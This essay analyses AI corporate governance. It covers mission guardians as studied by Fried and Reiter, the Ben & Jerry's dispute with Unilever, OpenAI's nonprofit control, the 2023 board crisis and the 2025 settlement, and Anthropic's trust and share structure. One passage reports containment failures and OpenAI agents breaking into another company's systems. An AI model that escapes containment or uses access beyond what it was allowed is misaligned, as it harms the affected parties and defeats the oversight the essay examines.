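Most critics expect mission guardians to do too little. They earn nothing by resisting growth, while founders, staff, suppliers and investors all have reasons to want it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that drift towards profit may be inevitable, and advises citizens who take the dangers of AI seriously not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

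Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. A company can pay managers more when profits rise, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to reward a guardian for it. If guardians also choose their own successors, investors can't remove them for poor judgement. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals" because they act on others' behalf but answer to nobody. These guardians may cause "double trouble" by harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they set out to do.

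Fried and Reiter see both problems in Altman's dismissal. Most of the directors who dismissed him left OpenAI afterward, and several safety-minded researchers left later. Their most detailed case is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak. In 2000 Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought it and agreed to an unusual division of power.

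Unilever became the only shareholder, appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. An eleven-member board became responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could, for instance, stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that damaged the brand. Unilever filled two seats, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one of their group.

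The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, because the closure would have devastated the local economy. If their account is right, the directors played the role the agreement was meant to give them, and Unilever was willing to bear the cost.

The public conflict began over Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in territory beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the Ben & Jerry's board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan to stop sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there because Israeli law bars companies from refusing to sell in some areas Israel controls while selling in others. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his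 licence at the end of 2022.

In the announcement, the company also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added this sentence against the board's wishes. The independent directors told NBC that the statement didn't reflect their position, and Unilever said it was fully committed to Israel.

Many American states have laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million in Unilever shares. Zinger sued Unilever and Ben & Jerry's, and a group of shareholders sued Unilever, alleging that it had hidden the risk of a boycott.

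The lawsuits and the states' sales of shares are better evidence of the harm to Unilever than the fall in its market value. That value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period around the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results at that time, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. Nobody knows how much of the loss came from the dispute over Israel. The chief executive's retirement, announced in September 2022, is also hard to attribute to the dispute, because it followed a failed takeover bid and the arrival of an activist investor on the board.

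In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the rights he needed to run the business to him, including the Hebrew version of the brand. He had been a licensee whose contract was about to expire, and now he could sell the ice cream indefinitely, which was the opposite of what the directors had wanted.

They then sued Unilever and won some concessions. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. A second lawsuit followed in 2024 over whether Unilever had kept the agreement.

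By the end of 2025 Unilever had moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum introduced a retroactive nine-year limit on directors' terms, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors appointed by the owner. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

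Fried and Reiter interpret this as a case of guardians with too much freedom, and they note that for more than four years everyone treated the directors as impossible to remove. But the outcome fits the usual criticism at least as well. The directors could make an announcement and start lawsuits, while Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the contracts, so the directors could not win the expensive fight they started. The paper discloses that Fried gave expert testimony in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes, so he is not a complete outsider.

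### Foundations that live on profits

Several large companies controlled by a foundation or trust have avoided such a conflict. Fried and Reiter attribute this to the controlling body's purpose and to whether the company has outside investors.

| Company | Who controls it | Outside investors | Does the mission clash with profit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hershey | A trust that supports a school, run by trustees who choose their own successors | Yes | Rarely, because the school needs Hershey's profits |
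| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | Yes | Rarely, because the foundation's research grants depend on the company's profits |
| Bosch | A trust with about 93% of the votes; a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the shares | None beyond the founder's family | It can, but no outside investor loses money |
| Patagonia | A trust that holds all the voting shares; a nonprofit owns the rest | None | It can, but no outside investor loses money |
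| Ben & Jerry's, 2000–2025 | Unilever, with independent directors responsible for the social mission | Yes, through Unilever | Yes |

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that companies owned by foundations are more common in Europe than in the United States and have done fairly well financially. Their success suggests that they are well managed, but it is weak evidence that a foundation would restrain a dangerous business. For example, a trust that funds a school with profits from chocolate has no reason to limit chocolate sales on health grounds.

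Like Hershey's trust, the OpenAI Foundation has more to give away when its company's shares rise. But its mission may also require it to stop a profitable project that endangers people, a task Hershey's trustees don't have. We therefore can't predict from Hershey and Novo Nordisk how the Foundation will behave when safety and profit conflict.

Bosch and Patagonia are closer to what the strongest critics of private capital want, since no investor can demand a return from them. A frontier developer would find it hard to copy them because it would have to pay for its computers out of donations, loans or its own earnings. OpenAI's directors had concluded by 2019 that donations would not be enough.

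### How much can an ice cream company tell us about AI?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission clashes sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors had no way to remove the guardians at the first two, and both went through a public crisis. That record looks less damning when measured over time, because the two companies have operated with such guardians for about 32 years between them, or roughly one crisis every 16 years. Ordinary boards also dismiss popular chief executives and start costly disputes. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis, but they don't estimate how often such directors cause crises elsewhere.

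Ben & Jerry's is also a weak analogy for an AI developer. Its directors took a position on a foreign conflict that had little to do with their product, and their own charter described the mission as "nonpartisan". A guardian at an AI developer will more often decide whether the product itself is safe. But the danger of overreach is in one way greater at an AI developer, because a duty to benefit "all of humanity" could cover almost any cause that a future director favours, whereas Ben & Jerry's had a list of eleven social priorities.

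More importantly, a decision that harms investors can still benefit the public. In the early-release example, a guardian who blocked the release would cost the company's shareholders $5 billion on average and save society $35 billion. Fried and Reiter accept this distinction. They consider an arrangement a clear failure only if the guardians also undermine their own mission, and they say they don't know whether society is better off when investors can't remove OpenAI's guardians.

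Fried and Reiter's remedy nevertheless leaves final control with investors. They expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy Anthropic's failsafe, a rule that lets a large majority of shareholder votes change or end the trustees' powers. They concede that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. If the main problem is that guardians answer to nobody, a court or public official could have the power to remove those who abandon the mission. That would make guardians accountable without returning control to the investors they are supposed to restrain.

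Even excellent guardians may achieve little at a single company. Fried and Reiter expect "unguarded" rivals to rush into any profitable opportunity that a guarded company gives up. This is most plausible when the abandoned product is easy to copy. Only a few companies can build a frontier model, so one company's refusal could still delay a dangerous system by some months. The others might also slow down partway, as they do in Gan's model. Fried and Reiter doubt that most companies would voluntarily accept guardians whom investors can't remove, so a government that wanted them throughout the industry would probably have to require them.

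## What happened when a nonprofit controlled OpenAI?

OpenAI is the best available test of nonprofit control over frontier AI, because its nonprofit board had full legal authority over the business and once used it to dismiss the chief executive. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a research nonprofit in December 2015. In their announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They reasoned that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing good.

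The programmer Simon Willison has compared the mission statements in OpenAI's yearly tax filings. In 2018 the nonprofit dropped a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. It kept the phrase about financial return until at least 2021. By then, the business it controlled had been taking investors' money for two years.

### How the profit cap worked

In 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and attracting skilled people. It therefore created OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but the nonprofit's board remained in charge. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

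The cap of 100 times their investment applied only to the first investors. An investment of $1 million could return at most $100 million, and the nonprofit would get the rest (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single digits. The table compares the original cap with a cap of nine times the investment.

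| What a $1 million stake would earn without a cap | Investor and nonprofit under a 100-times cap | Investor and nonprofit under a 9-times cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | $5 million and $0 | $5 million and $0 |
| $50 million | $50 million and $0 | $9 million and $41 million |
| $500 million | $100 million and $400 million | $9 million and $491 million |

The original cap therefore made no difference unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. OpenAI's leaders thought this might happen if the company built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

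Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and eventually committed about $13 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that the cap on returns of 100 times the investment did not apply to Microsoft, because it was not part of the first round. Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman saw no conflict with the mission, because OpenAI could refuse to license a technology if doing so would be harmful. The nonprofit also reserved the right to govern AGI. On paper, Microsoft had no vote and no claim to AGI, the most valuable technology OpenAI hoped to build.

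### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit had six directors in November 2023. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They needed nobody else's consent, because the nonprofit controlled the business and its directors chose their own successors. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

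The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Toner gave some in a podcast interview the following May. She said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors had a strong reason to act, whatever their views on the pace of AI development, because they could not oversee a chief executive whose information they could not trust.

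OpenAI's next board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's behaviour had not required them to remove him. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety, the speed of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without letting Altman respond. The board that commissioned the review took office as part of the deal for Altman's return, so the summary is not a neutral source, but its criticisms of the process are hard to dispute.

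Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, who eventually reversed the decision themselves. By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares.

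Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible. Without it, employees who resigned would have had to look for jobs one by one and leave their work behind. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and owned the servers that ran it, so the staff could have moved together and continued their work there. Late on 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed, joined by the former technology executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

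Toner had reportedly told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. This is a defensible position for the board of a charity that builds dangerous technology. By Monday, however, holding out would probably not have stopped the work, because most of the same people would have built similar systems inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. Even a board that cared only about safety might therefore have given in.

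### The plan to end nonprofit control

In May 2024 the new board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical decisions. Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first four members (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own company's safety. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

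OpenAI announced a much larger change in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had expected and that investors putting in that much wanted ordinary shares.

Charities and former employees tried to stop the plan. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its mission and plans. Former employees signed open letters from the Not For Private Gain campaign, and twelve of them asked the court hearing Musk's lawsuit to consider their objections. They argued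 that control over AGI was itself the charity's main asset, and that a richer charity without this control could not carry out the mission.

The price for giving up the nonprofit's control was also in dispute. In January 2025, press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. The next month, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Musk owned a competitor and may have wanted to make the restructuring more expensive, but his offer still made it harder to defend $30 billion as a fair price.

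The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power than any of these critics. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) reports that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers. In May 2025, after pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The two officials then negotiated the terms for several months.

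### What the attorneys general required

The October 2025 settlement left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with less power than before but far more than OpenAI had proposed. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Yes | No | Only in decisions about safety and security |
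| The nonprofit's power over the business | Full control of management | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and approves safety decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's approval on safety |
| The attorneys general's oversight | Covers the business through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Covers the nonprofit's remaining powers and the terms of the settlement |
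| The nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all returns above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of the equity, then about $130 billion, and a right to more shares |

The most important term in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. In the example above of an early release with a 1% chance of catastrophe, they would have to ignore the revenue investors would gain. They could still count the benefits to users, because these are part of the mission.

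The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and receive the same information as the company's directors. At least one other Foundation director must also stay off the company's board, though OpenAI had a year to meet this requirement.

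The agreement also gives the attorneys general ways to check on OpenAI. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its own rights. The attorney general can use that time to go to court but has no veto. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

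Not For Private Gain considers the settlement a substantial improvement on the original plan but points out several gaps. The documents that define the committee's powers are not public, and neither attorney general has spelled out everything that counts as a safety decision. Lobbying probably doesn't count, although a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with its mission when it lobbies against regulation. OpenAI also has to publish its 2018 charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This is one of the few commitments by any developer that addresses rivalry directly, but it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

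Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but both it and the shareholders can remove them. Shareholders need two-thirds of the vote and can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match shareholdings, the other owners held 74% of the votes after the restructuring, so they could have removed directors without the Foundation's support if about nine-tenths of their votes were in favor. That fraction would fall as new shares dilute the Foundation's stake. But the Foundation would still choose the replacements, so shareholders could punish directors for being too cautious but could not install their own.

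Microsoft's terms also changed. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from it. Microsoft kept its rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's wider rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI. When those rights excluded AGI, the nonprofit could keep it off the market if selling it would be bad for humanity.

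### What the Foundation gained and lost financially

The Foundation gave up its claim to returns above the caps in exchange for a larger number of ordinary shares. Whether this was a good deal depends on how much OpenAI ends up being worth. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and staff collect profits from the first $1 trillion of the company's value, with the nonprofit getting 2% of that and everything above it. If the company is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have had $10 billion under the old terms, compared with $130 billion from its new 26% stake. If the company is worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have had about $4 trillion under the old terms, compared with $1.3 trillion under the new ones. In this example, the old terms are better for the nonprofit if the company is worth more than about $1.3 trillion.

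The total of the caps is secret, so the break-even point could be much higher or lower. The example also ignores shares issued later. But it shows that the Foundation is now better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary commercial success, and may be much worse off if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, which is the outcome the caps were designed for.

The Foundation could recover some of this loss through a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The company was valued at about $500 billion at the time of the settlement, so a tenfold rise would make it worth roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant encourages the Foundation to favour speed over caution. The warrant seems a smaller problem than the Foundation's ordinary shares, because delaying a model for a few months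 would rarely decide whether the company reaches a target 15 years away.

More recent figures are less precise. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, roughly 23% of investors' most recent valuation of the company, $852 billion.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, had given it about $38 million. In a lawsuit he brought to federal court in 2024, he alleged that Altman and Brockman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, then used his donations to build a business that enriched them and Microsoft. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OpenAI replied that it had made no such promise, that Musk had once wanted a for-profit company under his control, and that he had waited too long to sue.

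In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's suit, which sought $150 billion (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI avoided a judgment that could have undone much of the restructuring. But a donor's failure to prove his claim in time, or at all, is weak evidence that the restructuring served the public. The attorneys general were not parties to the case and can still enforce their own agreements.

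The trial produced some of the best evidence of how the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model. It had caused other delays by requesting more information before a final review, and he said nobody had resisted. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of Weissman, a critic who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. However, OpenAI has not explained when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what they cost. If they were short and inexpensive, we can't infer from them whether the committee would block a very profitable model while a rival was about to release one.

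Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain considers this hard to reconcile with the settlement. It also found no public sign that, by September 2026, the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company, although the Foundation had hired people to give away money. The committee's members serve part-time. OpenAI had not disclosed whether they knew about earlier containment failures before July, when its agents broke into another company's systems.

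*OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025), an article on the settlement, reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent of a company whose board has nearly the same members. In July 2026, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

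The appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 probably did more for the Foundation's independence. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback and has worked on AI safety for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on its board and on the safety committee, but made him only a non-voting observer at the company. This appears to satisfy the requirement for a second director who does not sit on both boards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make this risk acceptable, and he asked outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify. The committee therefore has at least one member who is unlikely to underestimate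 the danger, though the others can outvote him.

### What a public share sale would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, Sam Altman ruled out going public that year. He told Fortune that it would be an "ill-advised moment" because OpenAI still had to work out what safety and alignment would require and how the industry and governments could work together (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The new target is 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

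A sale wouldn't automatically end the Foundation's control. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create most kinds of shares that could vote in director elections. But the Foundation's directors can give up their special rights, and new shareholders could dilute the Foundation's votes on removing directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's right to appoint directors and the safety committee's powers would survive a sale.

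### Did capital defeat the nonprofit, or did the board fail?

Those who think private capital defeated the nonprofit can point out that nearly every change since 2019 has given investors more. Investors first got a limited share of the profits, then an unlimited one. Microsoft's rights expanded to include AGI, and the mission stopped taking priority over profit except on safety. When the directors challenged the chief executive, people with no votes on the board forced them out within five days.

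Others blame the directors. Six people who answered to nobody controlled one of the world's most important companies, and four of them tried to replace its leader over a weekend without explaining why. Three seats had become vacant earlier in 2023, and the directors had failed to agree on who should fill them. If the directors had told staff in November what Toner told the public six months later, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter. Fried and Reiter argue more broadly that guardians whom nobody can remove may harm their own mission, and their argument fits this part of the story well.

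The board's mistakes help explain why it lost so quickly in 2023, but they don't explain the plan a year later to end nonprofit control. Nobody was threatening to quit when the new directors approved that plan. The crisis may have contributed to it, since it replaced most of the board and gave investors a reason to want protection against another sudden dismissal. But OpenAI's need for money had already led it to create the capped-profit company in 2019. A wiser board might have kept its seats and still come under heavy pressure to give up the cap. The need for capital therefore seems to explain OpenAI's long-term direction better than poor judgement does, although poor judgement seems to better explain the events of that week.

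Nonprofit control made a difference under either explanation. The nonprofit's control of the business was a charitable asset, so its directors couldn't simply vote to give it away. Two elected officials had the authority to object, and they secured a requirement that directors ignore profit in safety decisions, which Delaware law doesn't impose on other public benefit corporations. They didn't restore the cap or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. They still get most of their information about OpenAI's safety decisions from OpenAI, so they may struggle to tell whether the directors are meeting that requirement.

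## Can a trust and a public benefit charter bind Anthropic now that its shares are traded?

Anthropic has no parent charity, so no attorney general could demand terms from it as California's and Delaware's did from OpenAI. It relies on a public benefit charter and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake and elect most of its directors. Both now have to work in a listed company. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

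Together, the charter and the trust leave outside investors with almost no way to force a decision on the company. They do much less to restrain the seven co-founders, who gained voting power when the company went public.

### What the charter requires of directors

Delaware requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance competing interests, but the standard is easy to meet. Directors comply if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve.

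Suppose Anthropic's directors faced the early release described above, with a gain of $15 billion and a 1% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe. If they studied the risk first, a court would probably accept a decision either to release or to refuse. They could defend a release by saying they had weighed the risk against the benefits to users and investors, or a refusal by saying the danger mattered more.

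Shareholders need a minimum holding to sue over how directors strike this balance. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In May 2026 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so a lawsuit then would have required shares worth about $19 billion. Now $2 million is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. Many pension funds, charities and wealthy individuals could afford that, so the listing has made the charter much easier to enforce, at least in principle.

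Such a lawsuit would still probably fail. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must normally have owned their shares when the directors made the disputed decision, so a campaign group couldn't buy shares after a dangerous release and then sue over it. The court would apply the lenient standard above, and directors without a conflict of interest would rarely have to pay damages. Shareholders who think the directors spend too much on safety also have the same right to sue.

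Directors and shareholders can also change the purpose itself. Willison (2026) found that the purpose in Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation was AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. That change looks harmless, but a similar vote could remove the purpose altogether. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority for this, down from two-thirds, unless the company's charter requires more. However, the board must propose the change first, and the trust chooses most of the board.

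### Who the trustees are and what they can do

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, when it closed a funding round, to help directors balance profit and public benefit "at key junctures" with consequences far beyond the company. It created a new class of shares, Class T, that only the trust can hold. These shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Since February 2026, the trustees have had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

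The trust had four trustees and one vacant seat when Anthropic published its October prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government.

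The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must give advance notice of appointments to a committee of Anthropic's board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, one member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but Anthropic used an exemption that it has because a single body, the trust, elects most of the board. Advance notice gives the founders a chance to object before the trustees appoint someone, though not a veto.

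The public cannot hold the trustees to their task. Under the trust agreement, only the company and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust in court.

The trust has chosen at least four directors, though not all at the same time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. The trust's appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps had held the fourth seat until he resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, so for about five months the trust was entitled to appoint a majority of the board but did not have one. Under the charter of that time, the chief executive, Dario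 Amodei, could break a tie.

Zinner notes that filling one of the four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which isn't a majority.

Accounts of the trust's other powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the October prospectus explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees act through the directors they elect. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently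 capable model to someone else. The trustees could then ask their directors to stop the transfer and replace any who refused. This might take too long if the company planned to release a model within days.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, and only two of them carry a claim on the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
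| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a single share | No | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has a single share | No | 50.1% of general votes |
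| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, between 1% and 2% of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes Dario Amodei's stake as one of the smallest in decades for a founder still serving as chief executive when the company went public. But Lichtenberg calculates that the co-founders could give away 98% of their Class A shares and still decide general votes through Class F. Issuing more ordinary shares wouldn't weaken their control either.

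Ordinary shareholders can decide a general vote only if the co-founders disagree. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. For example, if one co-founder had left and the other six were divided three to three, a 60–40 vote among Class A shares would decide the matter.

Class F lapses once the co-founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any investor trying to take over the seats the trust doesn't fill. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would become the most powerful body at Anthropic.

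### Who wins a vote on a director or a merger?

For now, the founders decide three of the seven board seats and the trust decides the other four. A bidder who bought every Class A and Class N share would have a claim on all of Anthropic's profits but could not elect any director against the founders' wishes.

A merger would need the support of both the founders and the directors chosen by the trust. Delaware law generally requires the board to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it, and a company's charter can add to these requirements but not remove them. Four directors chosen by the trust could therefore refuse a merger that the founders wanted. If the board approved the merger, the founders could still defeat it with their 50.1%. Public shareholders could not block it at either stage. The same applies to an ordinary proposal to drop the public benefit purpose.

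The trust's veto depends on directors who owe their legal duties to the company, not to the trust. The trustees can remove a director, but they can't tell one how to vote. If one of the trust's four directors sided with the founders' three, the board would approve the merger.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic gave the trust a failsafe from the start, which shareholders could use if a large enough majority voted for it. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Critics saw the failsafe as a way for investors to disable the trust. Accounts from before the listing put the threshold at 85% of the votes.

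That figure is probably out of date. loops found no clause in the September 2026 charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such rule had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The October prospectus then introduced the founders' and employees' shares. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the failsafe now depends on these two groups agreeing, and outside shareholders have little or no part in it.

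Outside investors would have lost the power to change the trust on their own even if Anthropic had kept the 85% rule and applied it to general votes. All the Class A votes together would give them only 49.9% of the total. The founders, with 50.1%, could block any change, and to pass one they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

The failsafe that Mowshowitz describes would give Anthropic's employees a formal power that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023. If Anthropic's employees wanted to keep a popular founder or speed up a release, they could join the founders in changing the trust's powers instead of threatening to leave. Employees who own shares can now see each day what a costly delay does to the share price, though some might use their votes for safety.

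A failsafe controlled by founders and employees would also differ from the remedy Fried and Reiter had in mind, which left the final decision to investors. Founders and employees could still remove a reckless trustee, but they are the people the trust is supposed to oversee.

### What Anthropic has told investors

Anthropic tells investors how little influence they have. In the prospectus, it also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI and describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Buyers will therefore find it hard to argue later, as some Unilever shareholders did after the dispute over Israel, that the company hid its mission from them. This gives directors some legal protection if a safety decision lowers the share price.

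But the prospectus commits the directors only to balancing the mission against returns. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing in November added text on AI safety. More disclosure helps investors understand the risks, but it doesn't change who has the votes.

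Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The company can use the fund to donate to nonprofits or to support its mission in other ways. Each co-founder has separately pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. If all seven still held 240 million shares each, these pledges would be worth about $112 billion at the offering price.

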